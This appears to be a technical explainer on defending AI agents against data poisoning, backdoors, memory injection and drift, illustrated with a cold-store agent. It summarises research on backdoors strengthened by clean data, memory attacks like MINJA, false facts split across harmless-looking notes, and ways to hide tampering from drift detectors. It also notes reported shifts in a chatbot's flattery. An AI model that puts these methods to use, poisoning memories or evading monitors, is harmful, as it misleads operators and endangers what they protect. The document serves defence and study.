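Adding good data to dilute bad data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. A second copy, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

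The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Traits can pass between copies of one model through data like this, which looks unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

In a simplified version of the team's explanation, the model's tendency to answer in German is a × task + b × name, where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a number list and "name" is 1 if it mentions Michael. In the poisoned examples both are 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit equally well. Clarke and colleagues argue that training then tends to link German to the task. The model shows nothing unusual on ordinary questions, because they don't ask for number lists. The clean examples ask for number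 lists without mentioning Michael, and their answers aren't in German. This pushes a to 0 and b to 1, so the name alone then triggers German.

Clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones even without subliminal learning. The team trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 digits with a white patch and a false label of 7. The classifier misread 9.8% of other digits as sevens when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In another experiment, clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers when a trigger was present from 6.7% to 15.7%.

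The clean data has to resemble the poison, and there has to be enough poison. Both conditions could easily hold in the cold store's log, where every record has the same format. An engineer who suspects one batch of the log should therefore train one model on the full log and another on the log without that batch, then compare their forecasts, rather than train a model on the batch alone. The comparison reveals a backdoor only if the test cases include its trigger.

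### Poisoned documents in a knowledge base

A document in a knowledge base can affect an agent's answer only if the agent retrieves it. The agent usually retrieves the few passages closest in meaning to the question, so an attacker writes a document to match the question they want to influence. A large collection offers little protection, because most of its documents don't match that question. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes an earlier attack, AgentPoison, that succeeded 62% of the time with one poisoned entry among 23,000. That attack relied on a trigger and direct access to the database, so it would be harder for an outsider to carry out.

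Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the source and hash of every passage the agent retrieves, and looking for documents that keep ranking high in unrelated sessions. This can expose a document that targets many questions, but one written for a single question would not stand out.

In the cold store, the knowledge base would hold storage sheets and equipment manuals. These change rarely, so a person can approve each new version, and software can reject any file whose hash differs from the approved version's. Deleting a bad document is much easier than retraining a model, but any notes the agent based on the document stay in its memory.

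### How false notes get into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) describes four ways other people's text gets into an agent's memory. The text may contain an instruction to remember something, or the agent may have standing instructions to keep whatever seems useful. The agent may also carry the text into memory when it summarises a long session to save space, or when it turns a finished task into a procedure for next time.

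The team ran 3,240 attack cases, split between these routes, on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The poison entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and HERMES's in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Combining the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

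Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw only reads its memory when it decides to search it. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, the best-known attack on memory. The attacker needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users share one memory. They ask questions with added text that leads the agent to record a false connection, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. Over several questions, they shorten the added text until the saved records look normal. A doctor who later asks about the first patient gets the second patient's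 data.

In the original tests of MINJA, the attack stored the poisoned record in over 95% of attempts and changed later answers in over 70% on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a medical-records agent under more realistic conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). The agent started with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the attack changed the answer.

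| Memory at the start | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The attacker sent two poisoned questions in the first two rows and four in the others. The correct records helped because they resembled the doctor's question more closely than the poisoned ones. When the agent retrieved more records, it retrieved the poisoned ones too. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where memory may hold millions of records.

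That is probably too optimistic, because the retest covered one pair of patients and used an agent that compared texts letter by letter. Sharma ran a similar attack on an undefended agent with 20 correct records in memory, and the attack succeeded 65% of the time.

Attackers don't need an account to poison an assistant's memory. In July, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to office assistants whose memories already held a simulated working week. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants stored the poison about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The researchers had written the messages to match requests the user was likely to make. Correct records help only if they rank above the false one, and attackers can word the false record to rank higher.

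### Restricting writes and quarantining new records

The simplest defence is to let the agent save less. The cold-store agent could save only delivery dates and equipment faults, each in a form with fixed fields. "This cheese needs 10 °C" would fit neither form, so the software would refuse it, and the approved storage sheets would remain the only source of temperature limits. The restriction also has to cover what other programs pass to the agent. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) found in tests that poison arriving through tools or other agents did more harm than poison typed in by a user.

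Quarantine means holding a new record where the agent can't use it for decisions until it passes further checks. The delay generally helps the defender. Anthropic points out that, with training data, attackers have to choose their poisoned examples before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. Suppose the agent saves the earlier false note that the room stays cold for an hour without cooling. During a week in quarantine, software could compare the note with readings from the fallback thermostat's probe, which would show the room warming whenever the compressor stopped.

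Quarantine also delays useful records. A note about tomorrow's delivery is worthless after a week in quarantine. The store could act immediately on such notes when they call for slightly more cooling, within a limit, and hold back only those that would let the room get warmer. Training data can usually wait longer, because engineers retrain only occasionally. Dash and colleagues recommend quarantining entries from untrusted sources, but they did not measure how well it works.

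### Tagging and screening

Signing memory records keeps out anything that someone writes directly into the database. In Sharma's tests, it cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. It did not stop records that the agent wrote after an attacker had misled it, because the agent's software signs those too. If a note summarises a supplier's email, its tag should therefore name that supplier, and the name should stay attached when the agent condenses several notes into one.

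Screening means checking a record's content before saving or using it. Prompt-injection detectors catch only some poisoned records. The best detector Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with more obvious signs, such as explicit commands or heavy repetition, and 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. It wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for injections, it detected 85% of attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or false facts.

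Another approach is to have a language model score how trustworthy each record is. Sunil and colleagues tried this with two models. GPT-4o-mini gave all 23 candidate records low scores, so the memory stayed empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 records, each with a perfect score, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. A later filter based on the same scores would have let all 54 through.

Torres and colleagues built a more detailed screen with three levels of strictness. The middle level rates each record from 0 to 1 for origin (o), trust (r), type (t) and usefulness (u). It saves the record if 0.6u + 0.4r is above 0.4 and the risk, t × (1 − o), is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a plain fact, so a fact's risk is always 0, whoever sent it. A false fact that looks essential but comes from an untrusted stranger gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on the first test and 0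 on the second, so the screen saves it. This may be one reason the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the poison with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The strictest level also checks whether a record contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. It let in 15% of the poisoned records on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which did poorly with the long checklist. Adding a second screen at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. The defence did little harm to useful memories. For one memory system, the answers' similarity to a reference fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers did not know about the defence, and one who adapted to it would probably do better.

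### Records that look harmless alone

Suppose that over a few weeks the cold-store agent saves three notes:

- The five sensors were last calibrated in March.
- Sensors of this type read 3 °C too high six months after calibration.
- Correct the readings for known sensor errors before setting the compressor.

The first note is true and the third is sensible. The second is false, but it reads like a line from a manual and contains no instruction. In September the agent combines the notes, subtracts 3 °C from every reading and keeps the room at 7 °C while calculating that it is at 4 °C. A screen that checks one note at a time is unlikely to reject any of them. Testing the agent right after it saves the notes would not help either, because its behavior doesn't change until September.

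Gao and colleagues measured this problem with 1,227 cases on ten models. Some attacks used one openly harmful record, some split the harm across several plausible records, and others used a dormant record that does nothing until a certain situation arises. Without a defence, the poison changed 63% of answers overall. GPT-5 was the most vulnerable at 67%, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. The table shows the share of answers each type of attack changed and the share of answers that were correct without an attack.

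| Defence | One harmful record | Split across records | Dormant record | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Ranking by reliability of source | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
| Filter for unusual records | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Standard filter for unpredictable wording | 50% | 45% | 69% | 61% |
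| First three defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

The consistency check stopped almost all attacks that used one harmful record but let through more than a fifth of the others. Ranking by source worked best against attacks split across several records, perhaps because these fail if the agent retrieves only some of the pieces. The wording filter reduced correct answers by a third and stopped almost no attacks. The other defences had little effect on normal work, so combining them is worthwhile. However, the team wrote the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each defence.

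Screening notes at retrieval is more likely to catch poisoned ones than screening them when they are saved, because the screen can check the three sensor notes together with the decision they lead to, including the reason for the planned 3 °C warming of the room. A limit on the compressor that no note can change would protect the stock even if the screen failed.

### Voting among separately trained models

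Defenders can also limit the effect of any one record without having to recognise it as poisoned. For training data, one way is to train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting.

Suppose engineers split a year of the cold-store log into 50 parts, assigning each whole day to one part at random, and train a small model on each part. Each model then predicts whether the room will still be below 6 °C in half an hour if the compressor stays off. In this example, 38 models predict that it will not and 12 predict that it will.

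A corrupted part can change only the vote of the model trained on it. Each changed vote cuts the lead of 26 by 2, because the majority loses a vote and the minority gains it. With 12 corrupted parts, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so the answer is still no whatever the attacker wrote in them. With 13, the attacker can force a 25 to 25 tie, in which case the agent should keep cooling.

Since each day belongs to one part, someone who falsifies the log for 12 days can't change this answer. If engineers instead assigned single rounds to parts at random, 250 false rounds from less than one day would probably reach nearly all 50 parts, too many for the guarantee to hold. Engineers should therefore put records that one attacker could corrupt together into the same part.

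The guarantee applies to one question at a time. An answer that won by 27 votes to 23 would survive only one corrupted part. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the original answer was right, and it fails if someone tampers with software that processes all the parts. Each model learns from only about seven days of data, so it will forecast less accurately than a model trained on the whole year. Fifty small forecasting models are cheap to train, but few organisations could afford to train a large language model 50 times.

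Sharma describes RobustRAG, a similar method for knowledge bases that has a model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. Its guarantee assumes a fixed collection and a known limit on the number of poisoned passages. But an agent's memory keeps growing, and an attacker who can talk to the agent can keep adding to it.

### What the SMSR certificate guarantees

SMSR, Sharma's defence for memory, combines signed records with random sampling. It answers each question in four steps:

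1. Retrieve the 20 signed records closest to the question.
2. Pick 5 of them at random and have the model answer using only those.
3. Repeat the second step until there are five answers.
4. Have a language model judge each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and return an answer with the most common verdict.

If one of the 20 records is poisoned, each sample has a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance of including it. In the worst case, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever a sample includes that record. The attacker still needs a majority, so the record must appear in at least three of the five samples. The probability of this is 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵, or about 10.4%. The certificate is this upper limit on the attack's success rate. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

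The limit rises quickly with more poisoned records, to 40% for two among the 20 and 68% for three. To keep the limit at 10% or less, the agent would have to retrieve 39 records if two were poisoned, or 57 if three were. The agent also needs enough correct records to fill the list. With only ten correct records and one poisoned one, the limit was 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%.

The certificate holds only if the signing key stays secret and something else limits how many poisoned records an attacker can get into the list. Sharma suggests quotas for each user and a filter for near-duplicates. The judge is harder to provide, because a working agent doesn't have the known correct and malicious answers that came with every question in the experiments. The cold-store agent could instead group answers by the temperature they recommend.

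Grouping answers by exact wording would be a mistake, because poisoned answers tend to repeat one specific claim while honest answers vary in wording. On one set of 15 questions, the attacker won 93% of votes counted by wording and 13% of votes counted by verdict.

The proof also doesn't fully match the procedure, because it counts only cases where at least three of the five answers are malicious. The procedure returns the most common of three possible verdicts, so two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth gives the third verdict. An operator can fix this by requiring at least three matching answers and using the fallback otherwise.

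Random sampling may work better against split attacks than the certificate suggests. If an attack needs three notes together, like the one on the sensor readings, the chance that a sample of 5 from 20 contains all three is (5/20) × (4/19) × (3/18), or 0.9%. Sharma did not test such attacks. A sample would also be just as unlikely to contain all three notes when honest information is spread over them.

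SMSR also lowered the agent's accuracy on clean questions from 90% to 85% and increased the model calls per question from one to ten. A simpler defence, which compares the model's answers with and without memory and ignores the memory if they differ, reduced the attack success rate to 3.8% in the same test but offers no guarantee. It did well because the model knew nothing about the fictional company's rules, so the two answers always differed. For the same reason, it would presumably have rejected correct memories about the company too.

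### Keeping versions and rolling back

Some poisoned records will get through, so defenders need dated copies of the memory, knowledge base, training data and model, stored where the agent can't change them. Removing a bad record usually works once someone has found it. When Gao and colleagues removed the poisoned records from what the model read, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct again. Unlike the researchers, who knew which records to remove, defenders have to find the poisoned ones first.

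Copies of an agent's memory need to go back further than poison is likely to lie dormant, which for seasonal equipment means at least a year. Suppose an engineer discovers in September that the note about sensors reading 3 °C too high is false. The note may have been there since April, in which case restoring an August copy would not remove it. If the store keeps copies for only 90 days, every copy would contain the note.

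Restoring an old copy also deletes all the good notes written since. With provenance records, the engineer can instead remove the false note and everything the agent derived from it, then rerun some past decisions to check that they change as expected. Procedures need particular care, because deleting the text that first suggested a bad step leaves the step in place. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps improving its own procedures treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, and builds later versions around it.

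Recovering from a poisoned model takes more work. The engineer puts an older model back into service, removes the suspect records from the training data and trains a new model. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is not a reliable shortcut. It weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but slowly, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data.

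## Detecting drift and deciding when to adapt

Restoring an older model removes the effects of recent poisoned data, but it also removes what the model learned about recent changes. If the cold store's door seal has worn out since engineers saved the older copy, the restored model will underestimate how fast the room warms. The agent eventually has to learn from new data, and its operators have to decide when.

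The NSA data-security sheet describes accuracy loss from drift as natural and expected. It warns that the loss usually starts small and gets harder to correct the longer it is left. How often to check depends on the application. For high-stakes uses such as healthcare, the sheet recommends continuously monitoring the model's performance and directly analysing the input data.

### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

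Drift can change the distribution of the outcomes, P(Y), as well as the distribution of the inputs, P(X), and the relation between the two, P(Y | X). The three are linked, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y | X) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

Suppose X is whether the loading doors are busy or quiet, and Y is whether the room would warm above 6 °C within half an hour if the compressor stayed off.

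| Situation | Share of busy periods | Chance of passing 6 °C when busy | Chance when quiet | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30% | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| Busy summer | 60% | 40% | 10% | 28% |
| Worn door seal | 30% | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| New air curtain, faulty heater | 30% | 5% | 25% | 19% |

In the busy summer, P(X) and P(Y) both change, but a model that has learned the 40% and 10% risks needs no update. With the worn seal, the doors are no busier than before, so a monitor that checks only the inputs detects no change, even though the model now underestimates the risk in both situations.

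The drift in the last row is harder to detect. Staff have installed an air curtain that keeps the room cooler at busy times, while a faulty defrost heater warms it at quiet times. The two effects cancel out on average, so neither P(X) nor P(Y) has changed. To notice the drift, someone would have to compare forecasts with outcomes separately for busy and quiet periods.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call these virtual and real drift. They point out that virtual drift can still trigger false alarms and unnecessary retraining.

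Drift also varies in speed. A switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit causes sudden drift. An ageing sensor drifts incrementally, so if the change starts at time t₁ and ends at t₂, the new condition has a weight of (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) at any time t between them. In gradual drift, as Korycki and Krawczyk use the term, old and new conditions alternate and the new ones become more frequent, as warm days do in spring. Old conditions can also return, which is a reason to keep models trained on them, such as last summer's.

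### A baseline that follows a false reading

Suppose one sensor's reports fall by 0.1 °C with each reading while the true temperature stays at 4 °C, and ignore noise for now. The agent compares each reading with the mean of the previous 12, an hour of data, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 0.9 °C.

The alarm never goes off, even when the sensor reports 1.6 °C after two hours, because the baseline consists of the sensor's own recent reports and falls with them. The 12 readings in the baseline are on average 6.5 readings old, so their mean is 6.5 × 0.1 = 0.65 °C above the newest report. The gap reaches this size at the twelfth reading and then stays constant.

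A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches the shift by adding up small deviations from a fixed reference:

1. Choose a reference from trusted data, here 4.0 °C, and do not update it automatically.
2. Take the size of each reading's deviation from the reference and subtract an allowance for ordinary variation, here 0.15 °C.
3. Add the result to a running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it becomes negative.
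4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, here 1.5 °C.

In symbols, Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + |xₙ − 4.0| − 0.15), where xₙ is the latest reading and the sum starts at zero.

| Reading | Reported temperature | Gap to mean of previous 12 | Deviation from 4.0 °C | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 °C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 °C | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3.7 °C | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.6 °C | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
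| 5 | 3.5 °C | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 3.4 °C | 0.48 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 3.3 °C | 0.53 | 0.7 | 1.80 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the seventh reading, when the sensor is off by 0.7 °C.

Real sensors are noisy, so they need a slightly different version. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C produces an average deviation of 0.24 °C. This is more than the allowance, so the sum would reach the limit in about an hour and a half even if nothing had changed. The usual solution is to keep separate sums for readings above and below the reference, so that errors in opposite directions offset each other. If the noise is independent and follows a bell curve, each sensor would then give a false alarm about once every day and a half. Raising the limit to 2.4 °C would reduce this to about one a month and delay the alarm in the noise-free example by only one reading.

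A CUSUM cannot distinguish false readings from true ones, so it also raises an alarm if the room really gets colder. If the temperature normally varies, the agent can apply the CUSUM to the difference between the sensor's reading and that of the fallback thermostat's probe. An attacker can still keep the sensor's reading off by 0.15 °C indefinitely without triggering an alarm, but an error that small does little harm.

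### Comparing two windows with ADWIN

A CUSUM needs a reference and an allowance that suit the data. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, chooses its own comparison period instead. It works on values between 0 and 1, such as a record of whether each forecast was right (0) or wrong (1):

1. Add the newest value to a window of recent values.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their means. Try many different splits.
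3. If the means differ by more than a threshold for any split, report a change and drop the oldest values.
4. Repeat until no split exceeds the threshold.

The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the highest chance of a false alarm that the operator accepts each time the test runs. The n inside the logarithm compensates for trying many splits, since each one is another chance of a false alarm.

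Suppose the cold-store agent makes a half-hour forecast every half hour and counts it as a miss if it is off by more than 0.8 °C. With 100 forecasts in each part and δ = 0.05, m is 50 and the threshold is √(ln 16,000 / 100), or 0.31. If 10% of the older forecasts were misses, more than 41% of the newer ones would have to be misses to trigger an alarm. With 400 forecasts in each part, the threshold falls to 0.17, but collecting 400 new forecasts takes more than eight days.

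This threshold is cautious because it assumes only that the values are independent and lie within a known range. For raw temperatures on a scale from 0 °C to 10 °C, a threshold of 0.31 would mean 3.1 °C, so a CUSUM is better there. A second version uses the measured variance and is tighter for steady signals. Forecasts made every 5 minutes would not be independent, because they would mostly cover the same half hour.

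### Counting errors once outcomes arrive

Comparing forecasts with true outcomes is the most direct way to detect a change in P(Y | X). The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, tracks a model's error rate p. After i forecasts, the standard deviation of p due to chance is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, called pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ and reports drift when p + s exceeds pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ.

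If 20 of the first 200 forecasts are misses, p is 0.10 and s is 0.021, which puts the warning level at 0.142 and the drift level at 0.164. If the miss rate then jumps to 40%, the warning comes after about 15 more forecasts and the drift alarm after about 32, or 16 hours. After 2,000 forecasts at a 10% miss rate instead of 200, the same jump would take more than 90 forecasts to detect, because the new results are averaged with many more old ones. Later versions of DDM discard old results for this reason.

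Korycki and Krawczyk explain that a system can start collecting recent examples at the warning and train a replacement model in the background, then switch to it if the drift alarm follows. Another common detector, the Page-Hinkley test, adds up differences between current and past accuracy, much as a CUSUM adds up deviations in temperature.

Error monitoring works only if the recorded outcomes are correct and arrive in time. The agent can check a half-hour temperature forecast after half an hour, but damage to stock may take days to appear. Often someone has to label cases by hand, and in Korycki and Krawczyk's tests existing detectors did much worse when only 5% to 30% of the data had labels. The outcomes must also come from a source that an attacker can't change. During the gateway attack that lowers all five readings, forecasts may match the reported temperatures perfectly, so the agent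 should check its forecasts against the thermostat's probe.

### When tools change

A language-model agent can become less accurate when its tools change, even if nothing changes in the cold store. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured this by altering tools without changing what they do. On 300 tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-9B lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers renamed or reordered the tools' input fields, 1.3 points when they altered the tools' descriptions, and 4.7 points when they added one similar-looking tool. Adding a second temperature tool that reads the loading dock would therefore probably be riskier for the cold store than renaming a field.

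The team also tested a repair step. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the current format. If the call is invalid, the model gets a list of the errors and tries again. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on the same tasks, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on a second set with more severe changes. Simply repeating the request raised accuracy to only 72.7% and 61.0%. Some of the improvement came from fixing calls that the model got wrong even before the tools changed. GPT-4o-mini needed the repair less, since its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on the second set.

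The repair step can't detect a call that has the right format but the wrong content. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also warn that the step could hide an attack by helping the agent use a malicious tool that someone has added to the list. They recommend checking the provenance of every new tool.

Many agents keep a library of "skills", reusable instructions for tasks such as setting up a server, and these go out of date too. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a monitor should check only the details a skill depends on, such as a version number in an installation command but not the same number in a comment. A monitor that checked every web address and version number gave false alarms in 40% of the cases where nothing important had changed. The paper's own monitor gave none in 599 such cases and still found 76% of the known problems. A language model's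 repairs succeeded 10% of the time when it was told only that the skill was out of date, and 78% of the time when it was told exactly which detail was.

### When the model changes

An updated model can be better on average and still fail at tasks the old one handled. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates of small open models. Over five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on programming tasks, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that its predecessor had solved.

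Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would predict these failures, such as low confidence, but none worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This helps only if the old model corrects more answers than it makes wrong. It clearly did so in one of the three cases they highlight, with a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

Operators who use a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 through the same interface in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviours such as flattery were about ten times as intense as good ones such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o gave similar results both times, so a difference in the test procedure is less likely to explain the shift in ChatGPT-5's results.

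*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a change even in a version of GPT-4o with a fixed date in its name. In May 2026, the model's judgements strongly influenced the preferences of the agents it evaluated. In June, the same test measured exactly zero influence in all eight runs. The paper infers that the model received an unannounced update, but a fault in the software around the model could also have produced the zeros.

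Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Changes to instructions can also cause problems that tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how one line asking for shorter answers passed weeks of internal testing in 2026, before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

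### Measuring a change in an agent's behaviour

To detect such changes, operators can save a fixed set of situations and run them through the agent again after every update. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic, the share of situations in which the outcome differs between two versions:

D = P( gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ),

where g is the agent's choice in situation x, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. A difference isn't necessarily a failure, but it shows which cases to inspect. The statistic misses a change in content if the type of outcome stays the same. In the cold store, two versions might both decide to switch the compressor off, one for 10 minutes and the other for 2 hours.

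Language models can also answer the same question differently without being updated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing it with another version. If two runs of the same version disagree on 6 of 200 situations, 8 disagreements between versions are no evidence of drift. A report of "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model rather than the AI system that graded its answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

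Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide drift. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same whether none or up to three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice increased. Operators often reduce reasoning to save time or money, so they should test an agent at every reasoning setting it will use. The experiments covered only two small models, and only Qwen3.5-9B could reason before answering.

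*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes gates that block a model update until it has passed the operator's own tests. A gate works when the operator decides which version to run. If the provider can change a model without notice, the operator also has to repeat the tests on a schedule, for example every night.

### When an attacker causes the drift

All these detectors respond to change, whoever causes it. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) used the term "adversarial concept drift" for changes caused by an attacker. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) described the problem for systems that learn continuously from a data stream. An attacker can fake a change while conditions are stable, so that the system adapts to false data, or send contradictory data during a real change to slow or prevent adaptation. In both cases, false examples that look new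 and informative can use up data labelers' time.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish isolated false examples from groups of examples that form a consistent false pattern. A filter for unusual data may catch the isolated ones, but a consistent pattern looks like a real change. They added both kinds to 12 data streams and tested five existing drift detectors, each paired with a model that learned from the stream. They gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of examples, or inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. As the number of wrong labels grew, the models' accuracy often fell close to that of random guessing. With enough false patterns, it fell below random guessing for all five detectors.

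Their own detector held up much better. It uses a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data, and calculates the trend in the reconstruction errors for each new batch. It reports drift when the trend for one batch no longer helps predict the trend for the next, whether the errors are rising or falling. One modification limits the influence of extreme examples during training, and another switches off inputs that look corrupted. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiments don't show how it would do against an adaptive attacker. The paper's summary scores are also hard to interpret, because lower is better according to its formula but the highest scores are marked as best in its tables.

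Attackers can hide a real change as well as fake one. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved which changes a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. If both windows slide forward and have the same length, the detector misses any pattern that repeats once per window length. Suppose the cold-store agent compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before, and someone lowers the readings by 1 °C from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. every night. From the third day on, both windows contain one false dip, so they match. Even on the first night, the dip lowers the daily mean by only 0.08 °C.

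Lowering the alarm threshold does not remove this blind spot, although a limit below 0.65 °C would have solved the moving-baseline problem at that rate of change. Using several detectors with different windows helps, because a pattern then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. In the team's simulations, two sliding windows of 100 samples missed a repeating pattern that a fixed reference of 150 samples revealed. Detectors that test each sensor separately also miss changes in how the sensors vary together.

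Defenders can also use the blind spot. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a weekly cycle. One-day windows produced alarms at weekends, while one-week windows avoided these alarms and mainly detected the leak.

Timing also favours the attacker. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, points out that a defence that waits to measure drift always responds late to an adversary who chooses when to change. ConfGuard's patient attacker succeeded for a related reason, since every accepted prediction moved the reference.

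### Fast or slow adaptation

Adapting quickly helps an agent keep up with real changes but makes it easier for an attacker to mislead, while adapting slowly leaves it working with outdated information for longer. The length of the moving baseline controls this trade-off. If the baseline contains w readings and the alarm limit is 0.9 °C, an attacker can shift a sensor's output by up to 1.8/(w + 1) °C per reading without triggering an alarm.

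The table compares this with a legitimate change, in which staff move a sensor to a spot where it reads 1.5 °C higher. The table's values are calculated without noise, on the assumption that every reading enters the baseline, even one that triggers an alarm.

| Baseline | Time an attacker needs to hide a 3 °C shift | How long alarms last after the honest change |
|---|---|---|
| Previous hour | Just under 2 hours | 25 minutes |
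| Previous day | About 40 hours | Nearly 10 hours |
| Previous 30 days | About 50 days | 12 days |
| Fixed | Impossible | Until someone resets the baseline |

A longer baseline only delays the attack. A fixed baseline stops it, but a person then has to handle every legitimate change. ADWIN adapts automatically by dropping older data after an alarm, but if the change was an attack, the data it keeps is false.

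The NSA sheet's advice on drift favours adaptation. It recommends retraining regularly on the latest data, correcting errors in the data and combining several models. This is sound advice against natural drift, but automatic retraining also helps a patient attacker. The sheet also says that slow changes are more likely to be drift, which adds to the danger if operators use that rule to decide which data a model should learn from.

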